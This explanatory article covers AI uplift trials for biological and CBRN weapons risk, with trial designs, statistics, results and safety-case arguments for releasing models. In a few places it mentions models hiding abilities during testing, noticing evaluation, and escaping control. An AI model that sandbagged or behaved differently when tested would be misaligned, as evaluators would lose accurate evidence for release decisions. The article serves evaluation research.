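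The current version restricts how Anthropic may use marginal risk to defend a decision. The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's own systems pose relatively less risk once one considers the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly on the strength of such an argument, its risk report must cover:

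- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- any benefits of continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a "major role", the report needs explicit approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, as well as approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it thinks its own contribution is small.

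These rules make it harder for the company to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit how much risk the board and the trust may accept. The policy also doesn't define a "major role", so much depends on whether Anthropic's executives admit that they are relying on the argument.

### One company's restraint and the public's risk

Anthropic replies to critics that a developer can do little alone. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund largely agree. They think admitting that a promise to pause depends on rivals is more honest than keeping the promise and using an escape clause. Relying on the escape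 clause would tempt the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. But they also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

Critics reply that the public faces the absolute risk, whoever causes it. Suppose five developers each run a model with an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe by escaping control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6% a year. If one developer withdrew its model, the chance would fall to about 7.8%. Each developer could therefore truthfully say that its model accounted for less than two percentage points of the public's total risk.

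Anthropic's reply is stronger if the danger is misuse and the five models are interchangeable. An attacker who loses access to one model can then use another, so withdrawing one might hardly reduce the risk. Even then, the risk would fall a great deal if all five companies added good safeguards together, so both arguments support rules that bind every developer. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic's advocacy for such rules seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning implied. Anthropic published its proposal for mandatory testing three months later.

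## How uplift studies are run and what they have found

The strongest kind of uplift study is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, as in a drug trial. Any large difference in results then probably comes from the model. Some uplift studies don't use random assignment, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers drop the general label "uplift study" and instead state which AI system they tested, on which people, for what outcome and against what alternative.

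Those details matter because they bound what the study can show.

### Designing a trial

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they first choose a stand-in task, either harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills or a written plan that nobody carries out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with five laboratory tasks, which used harmless materials and together model a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon trial in which participants wrote attack plans.

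Either kind of task leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues stocked the laboratory themselves, so their trial provides no evidence on whether a model helps people get materials or set up a laboratory. They also tested each task separately, so participants never had to combine them into one project. In Amazon's trial, experts could only estimate whether a plan would work.

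The researchers then recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For most types of weapon, Amazon wanted people who had passed at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. It invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants.

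A trial's result applies most directly to people like its participants, so a trial with novices provides little evidence about trained biologists. Volunteers who work for pay in limited sessions are also motivated differently from a committed terrorist, who might keep trying for years. Finally, a trial usually measures the average effect, which could be small even if the model helped a few very able people a lot, and those cases matter most.

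Random assignment makes the groups similar in ability, apart from chance differences, which can be large in a small trial. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician randomize the participants. Amazon balanced its groups by how much experience participants had with language models. Some researchers have each person work both with and without the model. This removes differences between people, but participants may use in the second round what they learned in the first.

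The researchers must also set how much time and which tools participants get. The control group normally gets internet access, but keeping AI out of that group is becoming difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home. If the control group gets help from AI, the study will underestimate uplift. The result also depends on which version of the model participants use and whether it has safeguards.

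Laboratory work is easier to score objectively than a plan. Hong and colleagues measured the samples with instruments, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan in Amazon's study without knowing whether a model had helped. Another expert joined when two of them disagreed widely.

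Scoring only complete success can hide a lot of progress. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that researchers should take measurements at many points and watch how people use the model. The volunteers lost time because the model invented details about the laboratory equipment, which a single pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

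Finally, the researchers compare the groups, either as a ratio (for example, twice as many people succeeded) or as a difference (five more people in every hundred). If hardly anyone succeeds in either group, one or two extra successes can change the ratio a lot. Researchers therefore also give a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, usually a 95% confidence interval. If that range includes zero effect, they call the result "not statistically significant", meaning that chance could plausibly explain the difference. The model may still have had an effect.

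### The first planning trials

RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published a trial in January 2024. RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts judged how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND found no significant difference (p = 0.64), meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

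RAND's trial provides little evidence about current models. It used public versions of models from the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered the participants. The trial also had so few teams that it could have missed a moderate effect.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had some training in biology. The control group had only the internet. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and their answers were marked out of 10. With GPT-4, the experts scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness, and the students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these gains was statistically significant. The trial had a control group, although Gupta and colleagues list it with evaluations that had none.

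In 2025, Anthropic got a clearer result from its two-day weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hired 8 to 10 people for each group through two contracting firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). In a passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, received "much higher scores" than the internet-only group. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures, which are mistakes that would make a plan fail.

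The model had no safeguards, so refusals did not hide its capabilities. But the groups were small, and one unusually good planner among eight people can noticeably raise the average, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size. The participants also only wrote plans, so it remained unclear whether a model would help them as much in a laboratory.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

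Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices do molecular biology. They gave 153 people up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, describes it in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field.

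About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but most had very little practical experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups. The model group could then use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies and equipment to use. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

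The main test, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted all participants. The most noticeable gap was in cell culture, which means growing cells and keeping them alive. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). The model group also finished this task about six days earlier.

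Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the calculation leaves out 25 people, and attendance may depend on how well someone's work is going. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one would show a difference by luck.

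The trial gives better evidence that models helped people make partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the step. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Even so, people with models rarely completed the core sequence within eight weeks.

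### How much uplift the result leaves open

The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models. A confidence interval shows how far the true difference could be from that figure. One common method, Newcombe's, starts with an interval for each group:

| Group | Completed the core tasks | Rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and internet | 4 of 77 | 5.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% |
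| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% | 2.8% to 14.5% |

The method then combines the distances between each rate and the ends of its interval. For the upper limit, it uses the distance from the model group's rate to the top of its interval (7.4 points) and from the internet group's rate to the bottom of its interval (3.7 points). For the lower limit, it uses the distance to the bottom of the model group's interval (3.2 points) and to the top of the internet group's (7.9 points).

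**upper limit = −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = +6.9 points**

**lower limit = −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9 points**

The data are therefore consistent with any effect from a decrease of about 10 percentage points in the completion rate to an increase of 6.9. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, an increase of 6.9 points would raise it to 13.5%, slightly more than double.

Hong and colleagues report that the completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end is more than a doubling because the true rate without models might be lower than 6.6%, and the same increase in percentage points would then produce a larger ratio.

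The trial rules out a very large effect, at least under these conditions. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, or 21.6 points. Biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had together predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, or 15 points. Both increases are far above the upper limit of 6.9 points.

But the trial was much too small to rule out a doubling of the odds of success. The core tasks proved far harder than the researchers expected, so there were very few successes to compare. Using the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would matter a great deal if it carried over to real attacks.

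The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models make success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

The 1.42 figure is often the most useful summary of the trial, but it was not measured directly. It comes from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing the data, and which assumes that success at one task is informative about the others. The figure also describes a single task, whereas an attacker would have to complete a series of them. Its upper limit of 2.62 happens to match that of the measured ratio, but the two were calculated differently.

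It is also unclear how much the risk of an attack would rise with uplift in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This seems reasonable if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

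### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and watching. A chatbot can explain how to handle a sample without being able to show whether the person is doing it right. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone probably would not have solved the problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think less of them, while people without them increasingly believed a model would have helped.

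A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They focused on one core task that began at the computer, where participants had to choose the right materials and a way to combine them.

The original analysis may have overstated how often people failed for lack of practical skill. It counted 56 people with models who had requested the correct materials, of whom only 12, or 21%, completed the task. But according to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as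 12 out of 29, or 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial is therefore more likely to find uplift, but these findings don't show how much. Better advice on one step might only get people to the next difficult one, and participants who chose the wrong materials might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

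The trial's results were bound to age quickly. In a post for METR (2026), one of Hong's co-authors wrote that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a trial like this for every release. According to METR, the main obstacle is finding people who can organise such trials rather than money, since some biology benchmarks cost about as much. Adding another model to an existing trial is fairly easy.

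### Later trials

Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) than novices with only the internet. The researchers had expert results for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

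The figure of 4.16 needs careful reading because it is probably a ratio of odds. It can't be a plain average of the improvements in accuracy, since the largest improvement on any one set of problems was about fourfold. If it is a ratio of odds, a rise from 20% to 51% correct would produce it, although accuracy would have risen only about two and a half times. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models.

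The assignment was not fully random either. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, while another 47, who could program, each worked only with models or only without them. Still, design flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some novices apparently ignored good answers or failed to ask for them.

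Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, found less uplift. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans, and tested a model Amazon had not yet released. One group planned with an internet search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third used the search engine on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second. This let Amazon check separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one.

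Gupta and colleagues confirmed "material uplift" only for radiological plans, and biological plans showed the least uplift. To meet their definition, the model had to raise the score on at least one measure of a plan's quality by at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans, and both increases had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A model could therefore help somewhat with biological planning and still not meet this strict standard.

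Expert-level instruction didn't necessarily lead to better plans. In every domain, experts rated some of the model's scientific instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, from 19% of the rated sample in biology to 69% in chemistry. Yet neither biology nor chemistry met the test for material uplift, possibly because participants without the model could find enough good information through a search engine.

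Anthropic recruited participants with more training for its 2026 trials of Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise attempted difficult virology and planning tasks. *Section 2*, an online digest of the results, reports that participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Participants did worse with the newer Opus model than with the older one, which suggests that chance, or differences between participants, can noticeably affect such comparisons. In the planning trial, according to *CB Threat Models*, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

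These trials help fill a gap left by trials with novices, because well-trained attackers may benefit from a model in different ways. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which none of the trials with novices could have shown.

Other hands-on trials have been small or short. The Los Alamos trial had ten volunteers and found no significant difference between those with a model and those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues also cite a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute.

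Trials of hacking with human participants seem to be rarer still. The nearest is probably *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), whose design has freelance programmers repair vulnerable software under time pressure, with and without a model. It aims for 60 participants, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. But it tests defence, and faster repairs with a model would not show how much the same model helps a criminal exploit flaws. Developers need human trials less for hacking than for biology, because a model can attack a test system by itself. They would still need them to learn how much a model helps an attacker who does part of the work.

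The table lists the trials that measured weapons planning or biological skills. Each trial included a comparison group that had no model.

| Trial | Participants | Model | Control | Task and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 15 small teams | Models from summer 2023 | Internet | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | GPT-4 | Internet | Answer questions on creating a biological threat | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
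| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Claude 4 models without safeguards | Internet | Plan to acquire a biological weapon; up to 2 days | Much higher scores, fewer critical failures |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 volunteers without laboratory experience | A reasoning model | Internet | Biological laboratory work | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Several, mostly from mid-2025 | Internet | Computer-based biology problems; up to 13 hours | 4.16 times more accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
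| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Frontier models of mid-2025 | Internet | Biological laboratory work; 8 weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with PhDs | Claude Mythos Preview | No model | Virology protocol | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 527 non-experts | Unreleased Amazon model | Internet search | Plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; 1 or 2 days | Material uplift confirmed only for radiological plans |

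### Why plans and laboratory work can give different answers

In a planning trial, graders score a written plan, so a participant can get credit for copying in a good paragraph from a language model. In a laboratory, the participant has to understand what the model wrote, carry it out by hand and notice when something goes wrong.

Giving partial credit also makes a large difference to measured uplift. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, and a novice without a model has a 60% chance of getting each of eight steps right and a 10% chance at each of the other two. A model raises the chance at each of the eight easier steps to 90% but doesn't help with the two hardest. If graders give one point per step, the average score rises from 5.0 to 7.4 out of 10, which most people would call substantial uplift. But the chance of getting all ten steps right rises only from about 0.02% to 0.4%.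 In a trial with 75 people in each group, probably nobody in either group would get all ten right.

Each trial in this example would give a correct but incomplete result. The planning trial would not show that almost everyone still fails. The laboratory trial would not show the roughly 25-fold increase in the chance of success, which could matter if enough people tried.

Mistakes can also matter more in a laboratory, where an error that a grader might overlook or take a mark off for can stop the work entirely. But laboratory work also gives people feedback. Hong's participants could see that an attempt had failed and try again for weeks, which helped the internet group as well. Someone who writes a plan in two days can't test its steps, so a model's advice may give them a bigger advantage.

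Rodriguez and colleagues found that some of the failures in the laboratory began with wrong advice on the computer, which makes the contrast between text and practical skill less clear-cut. A model that corrects those mistakes could produce more uplift in the laboratory without improving anyone's manual skills.

Planning trials don't always find uplift either. RAND found no significant effect and Amazon did not confirm one for biological plans, but Anthropic reported a large one. These trials differed in their models, safeguards, participants and scoring, so the type of task can't explain all the disagreement. None of the trials in the table isolated the effect of task type, which would require giving similar people the same models and having some write a plan while others did the corresponding laboratory work.

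## The case that a bounded study can support a release

Defenders of uplift studies argue that a well-designed study can justify a particular release, as long as the developer doesn't rely on it for anything it didn't test. They don't claim that one study can prove a model safe. Drug regulators similarly approve a drug for certain patients at a certain dose after a limited number of trials, then keep watching for rare side effects.

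Proponents argue that a bounded study, which tests one version of a model on one group of people, is enough to support a release decision with similar limits. Developers always have to decide on incomplete evidence, and withholding a model has downsides too.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date for as long as the system exists.

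The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not help cause the harm even without safeguards. It has four premises:

1. To help cause the harm, a model needs a certain capability.
2. The test is easier than the harm, so any model with that capability would pass.
3. The testers got the model to do its best.
4. The model failed.

If all four are true, the model can't help cause the harm.

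Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute set out such an argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). For the first premise, they recommend starting with the serious attacks that demand the least from a model, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In their example, someone with technical training but no hacking expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Developers may need a government's help to identify the easiest attacks, because some methods are secret.

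For the second premise, Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a person or model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer first measures how well people at different skill levels do with only an internet search. The model fails the test if it can't raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Experts or experiments also have to establish that success in the exercises predicts success in real attacks.

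The third premise requires thorough elicitation. To match the most skilled attackers, testers should try many prompts, give the model software tools and train it further on examples, until more effort brings little improvement. The extra training also makes it harder for a model to hide an ability. Attackers may still find better methods after release, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to allow for this. Independent reviewers can support the fourth premise by checking the results for errors.

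The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a company that wants to launch has an incentive to choose tasks its model does badly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a checklist for finding such problems. It includes whether the people who built a test had already assumed that AI lacked the ability, and whether similar methods have missed abilities before.

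Goemans and colleagues don't claim that their template guarantees safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, also without claiming that it would be sufficient. Such arguments are useful because critics can see which premise to attack.

Developers can no longer make the inability argument for every model. OpenAI could hardly make it about hacking for Astra, which it has placed at its "Critical" level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* explains that once a developer has confirmed that a model gives meaningful uplift, the developer's case has to rest on safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the same division between inability and safeguards. The inability argument is now most useful for weaker models, and for harms that even the strongest models can't yet help with.

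### Why failing tells more than passing

In a rule-out test, a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example of how a developer might report one. Before testing, the developer registers that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. Science undergraduates score about 60%, and answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and the developer would have to test further.

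OpenAI takes the same position in its legal document. Some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass an easy test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. (All of these figures are invented.)

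| Result | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| The model fails | 3% |
| The model passes | 28% |

A model that fails the test has only a 3% chance of being dangerous, but passing barely changes the estimate. The 3% depends heavily on the assumption that a dangerous model would rarely fail. If poor elicitation made such a model fail half the time, the chance of danger after a failure would be about 24%, slightly higher than before the test. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

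An uplift trial can also be part of an inability argument. In the 2025 laboratory trial, very few volunteers completed the core tasks even with a model, although they had a stocked laboratory and no need to hide their work. But trials rarely produce such a clear failure. More often, they find a small difference between the groups that is consistent with a wide range of effects.

### Setting the largest acceptable increase

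Medical researchers have a standard method for this situation, called a non-inferiority trial. When a new drug has fewer side effects than the usual one, they may want to know only that it doesn't work much worse. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, and recruit enough patients to rule out a larger loss.

A developer could use the same design to rule out an unacceptable increase in success at a dangerous task. If 5% of novices complete a stand-in task with the internet alone, and the developer decides that a rise to 10% would be too much, the margin is 5 percentage points.

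The developer also has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. With a one-sided error of 2.5%, a model that really raised the rate to 10% would wrongly clear the test at most about once in 40 trials. With 80% power, a model that made no difference would clear it four times in five. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the size of each group:

**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²**

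Here p is the success rate, which the formula assumes is the same in both groups. With p = 0.05 and a margin of 0.05, the result is 7.85 × 0.095 ÷ 0.0025, or about 300 people per group. The number rises steeply as the margin shrinks:

| Increase to exclude | People per group |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 15% | about 75 |
| From 5% to 10% | about 300 |
| From 5% to 7.5% | about 1,200 |
| From 5% to 6% | about 7,500 |

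These sample sizes are minimums because they assume that the model has no effect. If the model raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, the developer needs about 510 people per group to exclude a rise to 10%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about comparing models on benchmarks, and adds that a large enough sample makes the test informative but does not guarantee that the model will pass.

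Suppose the developer recruits 300 people per group, and 15 succeed with the internet alone. If 15 also succeed with the model, the 95% interval for the difference reaches 3.5 percentage points, so the trial excludes a rise of 5 points. If 20 succeed with the model, the interval reaches 5.4 points and the trial doesn't exclude it. An ordinary analysis would show "no significant difference" in both cases.

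In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object to that phrase for this reason. When a study finds no significant effect, they want researchers to test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. They also recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the example above, excluding the increase with 95% power would take almost 500 people per group.

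The interval in the 2025 laboratory trial reached up to 6.9 points, so if the researchers had set a margin beforehand, the trial could have excluded a rise of 10 points but not one of 5. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 300 people per group would cost about $7.5 million, which a large developer could afford. Time is a bigger problem, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then using that relationship to predict the uplift of each minor new version. The developer would run another human trial as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying.

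Statistics can't determine the margin, which is the smallest effect that might matter. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example, but this seems too lenient for biology, where forecasters associated an uplift of that size with twice the likelihood of an outbreak.

A test that is too small to compare two models can also be large enough to show that one model rarely gives harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes between detecting a difference between models and estimating an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful answers. If one model gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests and another to 0.5%, HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, has only about a 19% chance of detecting the difference. But if a model gives no unsafe answers to 400 requests, its true rate on similar requests is probably below about 0.75% (with 95% confidence).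 That could support a claim about safeguards against ordinary requests, though not against determined attackers.

Some researchers don't think uplift studies should aim for statistical proof. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends detailed descriptions of how a model changes people's behaviour, partly because regulators don't currently use such studies for a "go/no-go" decision. Those descriptions help explain why a model is useful, but some companies do consider uplift when deciding whether to release a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Meta's July 2025 framework, Meta may release a model if it "does not provide a significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario.

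Amazon also used a bounded study to inform a release. Gupta and colleagues report that its trial found uplift for radiological plans. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem, updated its content filter, and repeated the test. It released the model more widely only after finding that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds it had set in advance.

This is a sensible procedure, but Amazon designed its test to confirm uplift, not to rule it out. The test had only 35 to 49 people in each group and corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. To show that the model gave little help with biological plans, Amazon would have needed the whole plausible range of uplift to lie below its margin of 10% of the scale.

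### The argument from practical barriers

Some researchers think people overstate the biological risk from AI because they focus on information. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, point out that an attacker also has to get materials and equipment, make a living agent, test it and spread it. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Even experienced weapons scientists in the Soviet Union found it hard to produce new strains.

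Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The study with the most alarming conclusion did not compare using a chatbot with using the internet. RAND's and OpenAI's trials made that comparison, and neither found a significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but gave too few details for readers to judge the result. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate biological risk.

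The argument is strongest if the information is already easy to find. Suppose 80% of would-be attackers could write a good enough plan with the internet alone. If an assistant helped only with planning, even a perfect one could then raise the overall chance of a successful attack by at most a quarter (from 80% to 100% at that step). A planning trial that found large differences in plan quality would be much less worrying in that case. But if only 10% could write such a plan without the assistant, it could raise the chance tenfold.

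OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2024 when it judged that o1-preview and o1-mini posed limited risk, partly because a non-expert would still need hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace. The 2025 laboratory trial is better evidence for this view than anything Peppin and colleagues had, because it tested practical work.

It is reasonable to treat weak results as more reassuring when other evidence also suggests that attacks are difficult. But the early trials were too small to exclude a moderate effect, and later models have done much better on computer-based biology tasks. The argument also applies mainly to novices, because a trained team may already have the laboratory and skills and need only advice. Peppin and colleagues called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and said that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

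### Releasing in stages

A developer needs less evidence from a study to justify a release if it can limit the damage from a mistake. It can keep the model on its own servers, offer it first to vetted customers, watch how they use it, and admit more people gradually.

In the earlier invented example, vetted access reduced the expected deaths a model added from 100 a year to 20. A one-month release to vetted customers would add about 1.7 expected deaths (20 ÷ 12), so a developer can justify a first stage with weaker evidence than a full release would need.

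Monitoring also covers some dangers that developers can't test for. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can test for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has thought of. They therefore require a developer to monitor how people use the model and what attackers are doing, revise the safety case when something changes, and have an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. OpenAI's legal document similarly requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release "may no longer hold". A new jailbreak or a better method of elicitation could be one.

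Catastrophes are rare, so a first month without one is weak evidence that a released model is safe, but the developer can learn from attempts at misuse, which are much more common. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm might occur before a developer can respond, and that companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. Withdrawing a model also can't take back advice that an attacker has already received.

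This approach fails once a developer publishes a model's weights. People can copy the weights and pass them on, so the developer can't take the model offline or see how everyone uses it. Users can also apply elicitation methods that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. The developer can offer the model on its own servers for a few months first, but it can't reverse the release of the weights. Goemans and colleagues therefore think a safety case for an open model needs more foresight.

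The same trial result can therefore be enough to support releasing a hosted model but too weak to support releasing an open one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's framework allowed for this by assigning a risk level based on whether the company planned a closed deployment, a limited release or open weights.

### When the argument holds

A bounded study gives good support for a release if the following conditions hold:

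- **The decision is specific.** The developer states which version it will release, who will get it, with what tools and for how long.
- **The test is easier than the harm.** There is evidence, from experts or experiments, that anyone or anything capable of the real task would pass.
- **The participants are at least as able as the attackers.** A trial with novices can't support a claim about trained teams, who need a separate test.
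- **The tested model is at least as capable as the one attackers will get.** The testers remove its refusals and leave room for better elicitation until the next test.
- **The developer sets the limit first.** It chooses the margin before seeing any results, and the whole plausible range of uplift falls below it.
- **The developer can reverse the decision.** It monitors the model, and has decided in advance what would make it restrict access. For open weights, the evidence has to be strong enough without this protection.

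For instance, suppose a trial had ruled out a rise from 5% to 10% in novices' success at a suitable laboratory task. The developer might then offer the tested version to vetted customers on its own servers for three months, though it would need separate evidence about any customers with more training than the novices. Publishing the weights would require a new argument, because that release would go beyond the limits of the trial.

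## The case that a bounded study cannot show a model is safe

Many critics of bounded studies claim that such a study is not enough by itself to show that a model is safe to release. A few make the much stronger claim that no test before release could be enough. Most of the common objections support only the weaker claim, but models' growing ability to notice when they are being tested also lends some support to the stronger one.

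### Better tools after release

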